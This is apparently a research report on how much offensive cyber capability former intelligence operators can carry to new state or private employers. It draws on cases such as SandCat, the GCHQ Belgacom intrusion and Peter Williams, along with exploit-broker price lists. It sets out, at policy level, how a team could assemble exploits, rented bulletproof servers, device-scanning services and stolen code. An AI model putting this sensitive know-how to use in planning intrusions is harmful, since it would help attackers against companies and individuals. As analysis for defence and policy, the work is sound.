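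Most of the discoveries were possible because SandCat's developers had installed Kaspersky's antivirus software on the machines where they wrote and tested malware. They presumably wanted to see whether it would detect their work. But they had left on a feature that sent suspicious files to Kaspersky, so the company received their malware while they were still developing it. When a supplier delivered new exploits on a USB drive, the software examined those too. Bartholomew thinks Kaspersky obtained one exploit before SandCat had used it.

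Other mistakes helped Kaspersky identify the group. The developers' machines used an internet domain registered in 2008 to a military unit in Tashkent, which an Uzbek court case linked to the security service. The service's email system had an almost identical internet address. One developer put a screenshot of his desktop into a test file. The screenshot showed notes in Uzbek and the control panel of Sharpa, a new attack platform that SandCat was building for itself.

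Amnesty International's *Targeted Surveillance Attacks in Uzbekistan* (2020) also cites Kaspersky's attribution but draws no separate conclusion, so the identification depends on one company. It is still fairly persuasive, because the domain registration, the addresses and the language all point to the same organisation. The Uzbek foreign ministry did not respond to CyberScoop's questions for *How Uzbekistan’s security service (allegedly) began developing its own malware*.

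Hired veterans would probably have prevented most of this. Bartholomew told CyberScoop that if SandCat had handled its exploits more carefully, "we probably would have never caught them." An experienced operator would have spotted the antivirus mistake as soon as someone described the test machines. One good adviser could have saved SandCat several exploits, and would probably have cost far less than replacing them.

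But an adviser can only help a service that is willing to listen. Bartholomew blamed the failures on inexperience and arrogance, and said that many state groups in the region don't care whether anyone catches them. A service that expects no consequences has little reason to accept slower testing or to discipline a developer who breaks a rule. SandCat kept making mistakes after losing several exploits. Bartholomew suspects that its suppliers had stopped selling to it by then, though the move to home-made tools may also have been a normal next step or a way to save money.

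An employer would also need to hire the right veterans. SandCat's worst errors were in looking after its own computers. In the US military, that work is largely separate from breaking into other people's computers, and attackers have usually had higher status than the people who maintain and secure networks. An employer who recruits only star attackers may have nobody inclined to check what software is running on the test machines.

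Agency experience doesn't guarantee good habits either. SecurityWeek's *Ex-NSA Hacker Sentenced to Jail Over Kaspersky Leak* describes Nghia Hoang Pho, who spent ten years in the NSA's elite hacking unit. Between 2010 and 2015 he took home a substantial quantity of its programs and data and put them on his own computer, which ran Kaspersky's antivirus software. The material eventually reached Russian intelligence, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to 66 months in prison. In a letter to the judge, the NSA (2018) described Pho as a software developer it had trusted to protect its tools, and said staff received extensive recurring training in their duties. One case can't show how common such behaviour is, but Pho made much the same mistake as SandCat despite working for years among disciplined people under strict rules.

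The mistake recurred after 2019. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus describe a criminal who downloaded a free trial of software from the security company Huntress in 2025. Huntress's analysts noticed the suspicious activity, watched what the criminal did and published an account of it.

A disciplined team can still lose exploits through another customer's mistakes. Exploit brokers often charge less for an exploit they also sell to others, and VICE reports that groups linked to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were using some of the same ones as SandCat. When Kaspersky exposed SandCat's exploits, the Saudi and Emirati groups lost the shared ones too. "All it takes is one sloppy customer," Bartholomew said. Even a client with excellent operators would have to pay for exclusive rights or find its own exploits to avoid depending on other customers' discipline.

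### How long inside knowledge lasts

Former staff also know which tools the agency uses, how it gets into particular kinds of system, and what it considers too risky. A new employer could use this knowledge to imitate the agency or defend against it.

Detailed technical knowledge goes out of date fastest. One participant in the Dartmouth roundtable, who had more than 25 years' experience of exploit development, said that faster updates had shortened the time available for building specialised tools. A single Apple update can force exploit developers across the industry to rework their products. The devices people use have also changed. According to DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, almost all devices were desktop computers in 2010, but mobile devices now have about 60 per cent of the market. An operator who left in 2015 and did no technical work afterwards would find much of their detailed knowledge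 obsolete.

An agency can make this knowledge outdated sooner by changing its methods. The NSA told Pho's judge that the government must often treat classified material as compromised once it loses control of it. In his case the agency abandoned some important initiatives at great cost. It could hardly do that every time an employee resigned, so the knowledge of someone who leaves quietly may stay accurate longer than the contents of a well-publicised leak.

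US law gives some indication of how long officials worry about such knowledge. *Title 50* of the U.S. Code bars people who held certain sensitive intelligence posts from doing security-related work for foreign governments for 30 months after they leave. Agency heads decide which posts are covered, based on access to sensitive sources and methods or other exceptionally sensitive matters. The ban is permanent for work for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria, unless an agency head grants a waiver. Anyone who knowingly breaks the ban can go to prison for up to five years.

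The 30-month period that Congress chose doesn't measure how quickly secrets lose their value. The permanent ban suggests that legislators also worried about things that don't go out of date. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI issues IC Directive 712*, on the directive that implements these restrictions, describes a concern that foreign governments could gain access to former employees' "experience and expertise". A waiting period does little to reduce the value of that expertise, though operators who do no similar work in the meantime may get out of practice.

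The restriction also applies only to work for foreign governments and for companies or people whose activities a foreign government directs, controls or largely pays for. It appears not to cover work for a rich private client without such backing, although laws against hacking and disclosing secrets would still apply to the operator.

General methods last much longer than technical details. Joyce and the Dartmouth participants gave similar accounts of how attackers get into networks, although devices and software had changed over the nearly ten years between them. An operator who learned in 2016 to study a network patiently and look for neglected weaknesses would still have a useful approach today. Knowledge of how an agency weighs risks probably lasts too, because large organisations change their procedures more slowly than Apple changes its software.

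Operators who keep using familiar methods risk being recognised. Exploit writers can have habits that researchers recognise in work for different customers, and operators may have them too. The former employer is particularly well placed to recognise methods it taught. A client that wants to hide an operation from that agency may have to ask the operator to work differently, and so lose some of the practised routine it was paying for.

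## What stays with the agency?

When an operator leaves, the agency keeps most of what gives it reach, including its intercepted communications, its maps of other people's networks, its agents, its supply of vulnerabilities and its government's protection. A state that hires the operator already has some of these assets within its own borders, where it makes the law and can give orders to telephone companies, but it rarely has the same reach abroad. A private client has almost none of these assets.

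GCHQ's intrusion into Belgacom is unusually good evidence of how these assets work together, because documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA describe it from the attackers' side and the Belgian police investigated it for the victim's side. The British government has never acknowledged a role, but the Belgian federal prosecutor's office considers British intelligence the main actor, according to The Brussels Times' *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation*.

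### Intercepted communications

GCHQ targeted Belgacom because one of its subsidiaries handled the mobile traffic of people travelling in Europe and had links to hundreds of other telephone companies. To get in, GCHQ needed access to the computers of the engineers who ran the network. The Intercept (2015) reconstructed how GCHQ found these engineers. Its staff searched a store of billions of intercepted cookies, the small files that websites leave on a visitor's computer, for internet addresses that seemed to belong to Belgacom engineers. They used cookies from Google, Yahoo and LinkedIn to confirm who was using each address. GCHQ then chose three engineers, watched what they did online and redirected them to a fake LinkedIn page that infected their computers.

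An operator who took part in this operation could explain every step to a new employer and still be unable to repeat it. The search requires engineers' traffic that has already been intercepted, probably before anyone knew it would be useful, and the redirection requires access to their traffic as it passes. Without signals access, the operator would have to look the engineers up on public websites and perhaps email them, hoping that one of them opened a malicious attachment. That can succeed, but each email could alert the company.

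Signals access depends partly on equipment and partly on the power to make companies cooperate. In the United States, much of that power comes from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which authorises agencies to require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners the agencies believe are abroad. McKinney (2026), writing for a civil liberties group that opposes the law, notes in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* that the agencies need no warrant for this. Because people all over the world use American services, an order to a company in California can produce the messages of someone in Jakarta.

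The power to collect data from companies under Section 702 belongs to the NSA, so an analyst who resigns loses it on the last day at work. The NSA still had this power months after Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Attempts at a temporary extension had failed with opposition from both parties, according to *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Tucker, 2026). But *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a special court had approved a one-year certification in March, and that companies must keep handing over data until it expires.

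GCHQ also had help from allies. It discussed and developed its methods for attacking telephone networks at annual conferences of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In early 2011, Canadian colleagues who had built a similar tool helped GCHQ improve the one it used to find engineers. A former GCHQ officer may stay friends with the Canadians, but the Canadians can't lawfully keep sharing their tools with that officer.

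Some signals access is even harder to reproduce. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting AI model weights, notes that the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakened its products. A rich client could buy such a company, but would then have to wait for the right governments to become its customers.

### Servers, maps and test ranges

GCHQ's control infrastructure for the Belgacom operation was fairly ordinary. According to The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018), the stolen data went to servers the hackers had rented from private companies in India, the Netherlands, Indonesia, Romania and elsewhere. They retrieved data during business hours, when the transfers would blend in with normal traffic. In late August 2013, after learning that Belgacom had discovered the malware, they deleted parts of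 it from the infected computers within minutes.

The Belgian police obtained the names and addresses of the people who had rented the servers, but the names were false and the address in Germany was a theatre's. Some payments came from prepaid cards bought anonymously in Kent and elsewhere, which pointed to Britain but not to GCHQ.

A former operator could arrange all of this for a new employer on a modest budget, but would lack the support staff who prepare new servers and identities for each operation. A small team in a hurry is likely to reuse old ones, so a defender who uncovers one operation may find the others. DeSombre Bernsen reports that Chinese groups reuse infrastructure and are easier to detect as a result, though detection does them little harm.

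Preparatory infrastructure is much harder to replace. GCHQ had tools for scanning networks for weak points and for finding the people who ran those networks, and it could use these tools against any telephone company, not just Belgacom. Smeets writes that the most mature organisations have invested enormous resources in mapping networks. He quotes Matthew Monte, who worked in US intelligence, as writing that attackers "do not stumble into being 'right once.'" An operator without such maps has to start from nothing on each target and may have to probe it directly, which could alert the defenders before the attack begins.

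A simple test range is easier to get. Smeets notes that companies increasingly build ranges on cloud services such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. Military organisations still generally prefer their own, because they need to imitate particular targets closely.

Closely imitating a target's systems on a test range is difficult even for an agency. Belgacom discovered GCHQ's intrusion because an email server kept malfunctioning, and the problem worsened after a Windows update. GCHQ's malware was on that server and circumventing its automatic updates, so it probably caused the fault. People familiar with the investigation told The Intercept that without the malfunctions, the malware would have stayed in place for several more years. A team without a good range would presumably have more such accidents.

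### Permission and protection

An agency's operators have permission to hack under their own country's law, but they cannot take it to another job because the powers to approve hacking belong to offices. Senior GCHQ staff must approve any hack of a foreign organisation, and particularly sensitive operations sometimes need the foreign secretary's approval. Belgian prosecutors concluded in a confidential 2018 report that the Belgacom hackers had probably acted on ministers' instructions, according to the South China Morning Post. In the United States, President Trump's first administration allowed the secretary of defense to approve offensive operations, so Cyber Command no longer needed the president's approval for each one.

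British permission did not make the hack legal in Belgium, where a federal prosecutor opened a criminal investigation. The main protection for GCHQ's staff there was political. The investigators believed they would probably never be able to arrest anyone they identified or have them extradited. Europol, the European Union's police agency, refused to help, according to two of The Intercept's sources. A senior prosecutor ruled out asking Snowden to testify, because Belgium needed American help against terrorism and could not risk offending Washington. The British government refused to cooperate with the inquiry, according to The Guardian's *Belgium condemns UK over refusal to cooperate with inquiry*.

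A former GCHQ operator who broke into Belgacom for a private client would have none of this protection. The British police would probably help the Belgian police, and an arrest would not raise diplomatic concerns.

Even companies that hack on behalf of governments can't rely on the legal protection that government staff have. In 2019, WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. A US court found that NSO had broken the main American anti-hacking law, although it had probably acted for a government customer. The law's exception for national security work could protect most American contractors, but DeSombre Bernsen notes that US courts have not yet tested it.

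A foreign state that hires a former operator can make the work legal under its own law and refuse to extradite anyone for it. This protects the operator only while they stay there. US indictments of Chinese government hackers have achieved little, partly because the accused probably never planned to visit a country that would extradite them. An indictment would matter more to an American or British veteran with family at home, who would risk arrest by visiting them.

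### Agents and physical access

Investigators found that the attackers had also compromised the large Cisco routers at the core of Belgacom's international network. GCHQ may have done this remotely, but The Intercept points out that the NSA can intercept routers on their way to a customer and bug them. Even a skilled operator can't do that alone from a keyboard, because someone has to learn of the order, get hold of the router, alter it and send it on without a suspicious delay.

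Smeets quotes Charlie Miller, a security researcher and former NSA employee, who says that cyberwar still depends on people around the world "performing covert actions." RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes several that need such people, among them planting devices, bribing or blackmailing employees, and getting a chosen candidate hired. Intelligence services have officers whose whole job is to find and manage agents, and some of them work from embassies under diplomatic protection.

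A cyber operator usually doesn't need to know who the agency's agents are. An officer who does know them can't count on bringing them along, because an agent may be willing to take risks for a country but not for an officer's new employer. Without agents, the operator loses the best way into systems with no internet connection and has nothing to fall back on when a remote attack fails.

### How the United States and China obtain vulnerabilities

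A good exploit developer can find another flaw, but an agency needs flaws in many products at once and a replacement whenever a patch removes one. RAND argues that several layers of security and good monitoring software may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can defeat the layers one after another, along with the monitoring software.

Older agencies have also had time to build up a stock of exploits. RAND cites its own 2017 research, which found that a flaw known to an exploit developer went a median of five years before an outsider discovered it. AI tools that find flaws have probably shortened that time, so a large stock may now be losing its value faster.

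DeSombre Bernsen compares how the United States and China obtain vulnerabilities. US agencies make some exploits themselves and increasingly buy others. Large defence contractors such as L3Harris win the contracts and pass much of the work to small research companies or individuals. Foreign researchers with no government contacts sell through middlemen, who take a large share. A former White House cyber official told her that a researcher might sell a flaw for $100,000 and the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it.

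When the US government buys an individual exploit, several agencies decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to tell the software's maker about the flaw or keep it for operations. An agency with an urgent national security need can get a waiver. Buyers also demand extensive testing and exploits that are very hard to detect, and some forbid suppliers to sell the same exploit to another agency. The government therefore gets excellent exploits, but they are expensive and reach few users.

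American technology companies reduce the supply further by repairing flaws quickly. Google's Project Zero team looks for zero-days that attackers are already using. In 2020 and 2021, the team shut down several Western counter-terrorism operations because they relied on flaws in Google's products.

Chinese law requires every technology company operating in the country, including foreign ones, to report software flaws to the state within 48 hours. The authorities also encourage companies to include code that demonstrates the flaw. In 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software instead of to Chinese regulators. The regulators suspended a security partnership with Alibaba for six months.

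Software flaws also reach the Chinese state by other routes. The Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence service, runs a national vulnerability database that had 15 partner companies and technical units in 2016 and 151 in 2023. Researchers found in 2017 that the database's staff delayed publishing flaws that the ministry could use. Flaws from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, go to the police ministry, which gives those that need more work to private companies to develop.

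Chinese hacking teams then appear to share what the state has collected. In January 2021 a Chinese group began exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, two days before a researcher reported it to Microsoft. Several other Chinese groups were using the same exploit before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, and mass exploitation began the next day. Experts told DeSombre Bernsen that a few elite teams commonly get a zero-day first, and the others get it once someone outside has discovered it. China gets much more use out of each flaw this way than it would under the American system, but its hacking is easier to detect.

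Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, calls the American half of this comparison excellent but finds the Chinese half less insightful, because that half describes what Americans think about China. His criticism matters most for the account of sharing between teams, because outsiders have had to infer that sharing from attacks. The reporting rule is public, so it is much less open to doubt.

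Former American officials can take a small part of the US pipeline with them, namely their contacts. According to DeSombre Bernsen, exploit sellers struggle to find government buyers unless they employ someone who recently left government. A new employer would presumably find it just as useful to know which sellers are good. Nobody can take China's reporting rule with them. Another state could pass a similar law, but it would receive only the flaws found by people and companies under its control, and a small country may have few good researchers.

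### The size of state programmes

RAND collects several figures, all now dated, on how much activity these assets support. US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants, a term RAND uses here for both physical devices and software. For 2020, the Pentagon set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and another $2.6 billion for training. In 2023, the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly spent between $400 million and $800 million, an estimate that traces to a defector's 2015 claims.

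RAND's source for the 2020 budget is a March 2019 news article about the Pentagon's request, so actual spending may have been different. Spy agencies carried out the 231 operations in a different year, so dividing the budget by that number would not give the cost of an operation. The Chinese figure is the hardest to interpret because it depends heavily on whom the FBI director counted as a hacker. It happens to match the size of the Pentagon's entire cyber workforce, of which only a little over 2,000 are operators or capability developers.

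Training ten of the US military's most specialised operators costs at most $5 million, or about a fifth of one per cent of the Pentagon's training money for 2020. An employer who hires those ten gets something valuable, but only a tiny part of what the United States paid for.

The large fixed investment also makes an agency's next operation cheap. RAND notes that a state with existing infrastructure pays far less for one more attack than it would to build the whole capability. In 2011, US agencies could spread the cost of their tools, maps and servers over 231 operations. A client who wants one company's files has to pay for everything the team needs and may use it only once.

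### What a hiring state has at home

Suppose a state hires eight former GCHQ operators to get files from a foreign executive's laptop. If the executive visits the state's capital, the local phone company will hand over the executive's traffic, customs officers can hold the laptop for an hour, and the police won't investigate. Once the executive flies home, the operators have to work remotely and lose most of those advantages.

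| Asset | Hiring state at home | Hiring state abroad | Private client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals access | Orders to its own phone and internet companies | What allies share, or what its own companies carry | None, except on networks it owns |
| Network maps | Plans that it can demand from the owners | Maps that it must build from outside | Maps that it must build from outside |
| Legal cover | Its own law and police | Refusal to extradite; some diplomatic weight | None |
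| Agents and physical access | Police, customs and building staff | Embassies and any existing agents | People it can pay |
| Vulnerability pipeline | Flaws that local researchers must report | Foreign sellers | Sellers willing to deal with a private buyer |

Most of RAND's analysis of AI companies assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal model weights secretly from abroad. But RAND warns that the weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

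A state's reach from home also depends on which companies it hosts. Belgium is not a major cyber power, but its government was the majority owner of Belgacom, and The Intercept reports that the company's subsidiary carried phone and email traffic from as far away as South America. GCHQ had to break in to reach traffic that was already passing through a Belgian company. A state that hosts a similar company could have much more reach abroad than its size suggests, and former agency staff would know how to use it.

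## Which missing parts can be bought or stolen?

A client with enough money can buy exploits, implants and servers for the people it hires, or steal some of them for less. Intercepted communications and maps of foreign networks are much harder to buy, although a few companies sell partial substitutes. Bought or stolen code eventually stops working, and the client then has to buy more unless it employs someone who can repair or replace it.

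### What brokers pay for exploits

Exploit brokers buy exploits from the people who write them and resell them, often to governments. Brokers rarely publish what they charge, but some advertise what they will pay. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), publishes one of the most detailed lists. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reproduces the list, with prices from 2024 that TrendAI consulted in April 2026. TrendAI is a security company that buys flaws itself, so that the makers of the affected products can fix them.

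The last column of this table shows what each exploit might give access to at the marine engine company. A full chain is a set of exploits that together take control of the device.

| Exploit | Crowdfense's offer | What it might open |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain, no click by the victim | $5 million to $7 million | An executive's phone |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million | An engineer's computer |
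| Word or Excel | $500,000 | An engineer's computer |
| Microsoft Exchange | $250,000 | The company's email server |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | $100,000 | The edge of the office network |
| Windows, to gain higher permissions | $100,000 | Full control of a computer the team has already entered |

Crowdfense pays at least fifty times as much for the iPhone chain as for an exploit against a company's firewall. TrendAI argues that exploits for firewalls and other "edge devices", which sit between a private network and the internet, are underpriced for the access they give, and that this attracts states on a budget. TrendAI sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But its point is a good one for a client who wants a company's files, because the exploits that client needs are at the cheap end of the price list.

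These prices are what the broker pays the seller, and the client would pay more. With a markup like the one in DeSombre Bernsen's example, a $100,000 firewall exploit could cost the client up to $1 million.

Prices for phone exploits have risen considerably. Crowdfense was offering up to $3 million in 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. In September 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its offers for some phone exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million. It offered much less for firewall exploits, up to $200,000, according to Security Affairs' *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*. These offers predate the AI models that made exploit development cheaper in 2026, so prices of exploits for common software may have fallen since.

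An advertised price also doesn't prove that anyone has paid it. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) describes IRIS C2, a company that offers millions of dollars for zero-days. Its two managers are convicted felons with a history of running fake intelligence companies. A rich client with no technical staff could easily lose money to a seller like that. It may be worth hiring a former agency developer just to test exploits before the client pays for them.

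### Surveillance vendors and Google's count

Commercial surveillance vendors sell the exploits, the implant and the servers that control it, usually with training. DeSombre and colleagues call this access-as-a-service. James Sadowski, an analyst at Google, told Cybersecurity Dive that vendors often offer "turn-key solutions for the entire attack life cycle". The customer still has to choose the target. These services are expensive. The UAE and Saudi Arabia reportedly each paid tens of millions of dollars for spyware from NSO Group, the best-known vendor.

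Google's threat analysts publish a yearly count of zero-days that attackers used before a patch was available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) gives the totals. Google could attribute 42 of the 90: 18 to vendors, 15 to state groups and nine to groups that hack for money. According to SecurityWeek, three of the 18 vendor attributions and three of the 15 state attributions are only "likely".

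The vendors' lead of three is too small to prove much. Google could not attribute the other 48 zero-days, and if state groups used just four more of them than vendors did, the order would reverse. The two kinds of attacker also prefer different targets, which affects the count. Vendors mostly attack phones and browsers, where one successful attack can require a chain of three or more flaws, so one chain could account for the whole lead. Charrier and colleagues think the number of phone zero-days rose from nine to 15 partly because of such chains, and because researchers recovered more of them complete.

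State groups concentrate on edge devices, most of which cannot run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. Charrier and colleagues identified 14 zero-days in these devices and say this is probably an undercount. Vendors have also become better at hiding, so the missing cases include some of theirs as well as some of the state groups'.

The evidence that the vendors' share has grown is stronger than the evidence that they rank first. DeSombre and colleagues examined an earlier Google list of 129 zero-days, which began in 2014, and found that private companies accounted for 14 of the 72 with a known user, or 19 per cent. In 2025 the vendors' share was 43 per cent. The comparison is rough because different Google teams compiled the lists using different methods, but the difference is large.

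Google counts a state that buys from a vendor under "vendor". Clement Lecigne, who co-wrote the review, told The Record that most of the vendors Google tracks "primarily sell to nation-states". The count is therefore good evidence that states can use zero-days without having anyone who can find them, but it doesn't show that governments as a whole are responsible for a smaller share of the hacking.

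A mid-tier state can realistically get into phones by buying from a vendor. This is less useful against the engine company, whose designs are on a server. An engineer's phone may contain messages or passwords that help, but the state's own operators would still have to reach the server and take the designs.

A private client would struggle to become a vendor's customer. It may still be able to get zero-days elsewhere, as criminals evidently can. In August 2025 extortionists began using a flaw in Oracle's business software weeks before Oracle had a patch. In July a criminal group whose members overlap with the Russian gang Evil Corp used a zero-day to break in, which Google had not seen the group do before, while other attackers were using the same flaw. They may all have had the same supplier, though Charrier and colleagues do not say so.

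### Renting servers and phone-network access

Control infrastructure is the easiest part to rent. DeSombre and colleagues list domain names, private network services, control software and "bulletproof" hosting, meaning servers whose owners ignore complaints about how customers use them. GCHQ used rented servers in the Belgacom operation, and a former operator could arrange all this for a new employer.

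Maps of other people's networks are harder to buy, but a team can get a rough outline. In August 2025 the hacker magazine *Phrack* published material from an attacker's computer. TrendAI examined it and concluded that the attacker was probably aligned with China and had modest resources. The attacker had extensively used FOFA, a Chinese search service for devices connected to the internet, to find one brand of network equipment in South Korea and another in Taiwan. A hired team could find the engine company's firewall in the same way, but the search would not show which server behind the firewall holds the designs or who looks after it.

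Even signals access may be partly for sale. DeSombre and colleagues describe a Russian security company, which they give the pseudonym ENFER, that works for Russia's security service, the FSB. A Russian phone company had hired ENFER to test its defences. ENFER reportedly used what it learned to develop attacks on the signalling system through which phone networks exchange calls and messages. These attacks could locate a phone, intercept its communications and deliver an implant to some older Android devices. ENFER then reportedly used them inside the networks of its foreign telephone clients and carried out operations across the Middle East for other state services.

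This account comes largely from anonymous sources, so outsiders cannot check it. If it is right, a state could pay a contractor to track particular phones without building an interception system. The state would still have nothing like GCHQ's store of intercepted cookies for finding people it had not yet identified. ENFER got inside the networks because phone companies trusted it to test them, and a newly hired team would need years to earn that trust.

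### Peter Williams and the stolen components

Peter Williams took both skill and code from his employers, at different times. Williams, an Australian, worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the NSA, from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025). *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, in journalist Kim Zetter's publication Zero Day, adds that in 2008 and 2009 he belonged to a team that searched security products for hidden flaws before Australia approved them for classified networks. The work was defensive, but it was good preparation for the exploit business. By 2016 he had joined a company that later became part of Trenchant, which makes exploits and other hacking tools for the US government and its close allies. Nobody has suggested that he did anything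 wrong by taking his experience there.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, Williams later used his access to Trenchant's secure network to steal at least eight "cyber-exploit components" from about 2022 to 2025. He sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. The department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that a US judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026. The same day, the US government imposed sanctions on the broker, which it identified as Operation Zero.

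Stealing the code took very little hacking skill. Trenchant protected its code from outsiders by keeping it on a network with no internet connection, but Williams's position let him see everything on that network. He copied the files to a portable hard drive in Sydney and Washington. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) explains from court documents that he then removed details that pointed to him or the company. Williams also supervised Trenchant's investigation of the leak.

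The Justice Department puts Trenchant's loss at $35 million. That figure appears to come from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight items were worth about that much. Prosecutors wanted him to repay $35 million, but the court ordered him to pay $10 million, Zero Day reports. Neither sum measures what Russia gained. The broker, Operation Zero, agreed to pay a little over $4 million for all eight items, and Williams had received about $1.3 million of that. If his estimate was even roughly right, Operation Zero was getting the code for a small fraction of its value to Trenchant.

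These contracts also record what a broker agreed to pay. Williams was to receive about $240,000 for the first item, $2 million for the second and $500,000 for the last. According to a court document, the $2 million was consistent with the offers Operation Zero had advertised publicly.

Operation Zero made its first payment after checking that the code worked, and promised more if the code continued to work. Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The broker evidently expected the software's makers to change their products, and wanted someone available to adapt the exploits. It lost that help in August 2025, when the FBI confronted Williams and he confessed.

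An employer that hired Williams without the code would have had to wait for its first exploit, and it isn't clear how good a developer he still was after years in management. He did recognise "code he wrote and sold" when a South Korean broker was using it, so he had probably written some of the stolen material.

Stolen code is also hard to keep exclusive. Williams made at least one more sale after learning about the South Korean broker, and the US government has confirmed that some of the tools reached other unauthorised users, according to The Record. Each new user makes exposure more likely, as SandCat did for its suppliers' other customers.

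Outsiders cannot tell how much Operation Zero's customers could do with what they bought. The Justice Department refers to components, which may be only parts of a working tool, while the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) calls all eight zero-day exploits. Prosecutors have not named the products the tools attack. The US attorney said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices, and Williams's lawyer said his client chose those least likely to cause harm, but both had obvious reasons to make these claims.

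### Tools captured in use

An attacker who uses an exploit gives the victim a chance to copy it. Buckeye, a Chinese group that the US government links to a contractor for China's Ministry of State Security, seems to have acquired American tools this way. According to DeSombre and colleagues, Buckeye was exploiting a Windows flaw in early 2016 to install a version of an implant called DoublePulsar. About a year later, in 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published both the flaw and the implant in what appeared to be a collection of US government hacking tools. Buckeye could have found the flaw independently, but it is much less likely to have invented a matching implant.

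ENFER reportedly did something similar for Russia. Its staff studied malware that defenders had recovered from Russian government networks. One sample, from a campaign detected in 2014 and 2015, had arrived through a zero-day exploit. Russian researchers attributed it to a member of the Five Eyes alliance. ENFER reportedly adapted the exploit for its own intrusions and removed the countermeasures that would have prevented its reuse.

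Reusing exploits captured from attackers costs much less than paying a broker, but it requires opponents who use good exploits against you, defenders who notice, and a developer who can take the captured code apart. Larger agencies may well target a mid-tier state, and hired veterans could help it notice the attacks and adapt the code. A veteran of the attacking agency might even recognise its tools. A private client is much less likely to be attacked with a valuable exploit, and it can't choose which one it receives.

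Thieves can also take material that helps developers find new flaws. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which attackers broke into technology companies and targeted their intellectual property, potentially including source code and internal design documents. They attribute the campaign to Chinese espionage groups and suspect that the aim was to find flaws in the companies' products. For a team with a good exploit developer, stolen source code could be more valuable than a stolen exploit, because it may contain many flaws and remains useful after the company fixes one. A team without such a developer would gain very little from the code, although AI models can now do some of the reading.

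### How quickly an exploit loses its value

RAND found in 2017 that flaws stayed unknown to outsiders for a median of five years, which gives a starting point for estimating how long a bought exploit will last. Suppose a client buys an exploit chain for a phone that depends on three such flaws, and each flaw's chance of discovery is the same every month. Each flaw then has about a 13 per cent chance of discovery in a year. The chain fails as soon as someone repairs any of the three, so it has about a one in three chance of failing within a year and an even chance of failing within 20 months.

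The true period is probably shorter, because RAND's figure predates AI tools that find software flaws. If these tools have halved the median to two and a half years, the chain has an even chance of failing within ten months. Each use of the exploit also raises the risk of discovery, and an ordinary software update can break it even if nobody has discovered the flaw.

When the exploit chain stops working, a client who has only the code must buy another, while one who employs a good developer may need to replace just one exploit in it. A new exploit can take six to eighteen months to develop, so if a lone developer starts only after the chain fails, the client could be without a working one for a year or more. Several developers preparing replacements in advance could avoid most of that delay.

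In late 2025, Charrier and colleagues obtained a chain of exploits for a SonicWall device that lets employees connect to their office network remotely. The first flaw gave the attacker an administrator's session, the second let the attacker run commands, and the third gave full control. SonicWall had fixed the second flaw in March 2024 and the first in January 2025, so the chain no longer worked against a device with current software. SonicWall didn't know about the third flaw until Google reported it, and patched it in December 2025. Charrier and colleagues note that an attacker could have combined the third flaw with a newly discovered way of running commands. Until December, therefore, a skilled developer could have rebuilt the chain around the third flaw, while someone who had only bought the chain could use it only on devices that lacked the earlier patches.

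Old attack code can stay useful for years because some devices are not updated. Help Net Security's *Coruna* describes a kit for breaking into iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Most of the flaws it exploited were years old, and Apple had repaired most or all of them. A surveillance company's customer was nevertheless using the kit in February 2025. A suspected Russian espionage group put it on Ukrainian websites that July, and by December it was on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites. These later users could wait for anyone with a phone running old software to visit. A client who wants the files of one company with up-to-date equipment cannot do this, so for that client the kit had lost most of its value before any of these attacks began.

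## Does expertise still work outside the organisation that produced it?

A client whose exploits keep going out of date needs people who can develop new ones and who work as well for the client as they did for the agency. Exploit developers will probably do so. Planners, reviewers and managers are likely to lose more of their effectiveness, because their performance at the agency depended partly on the colleagues and routines around them.

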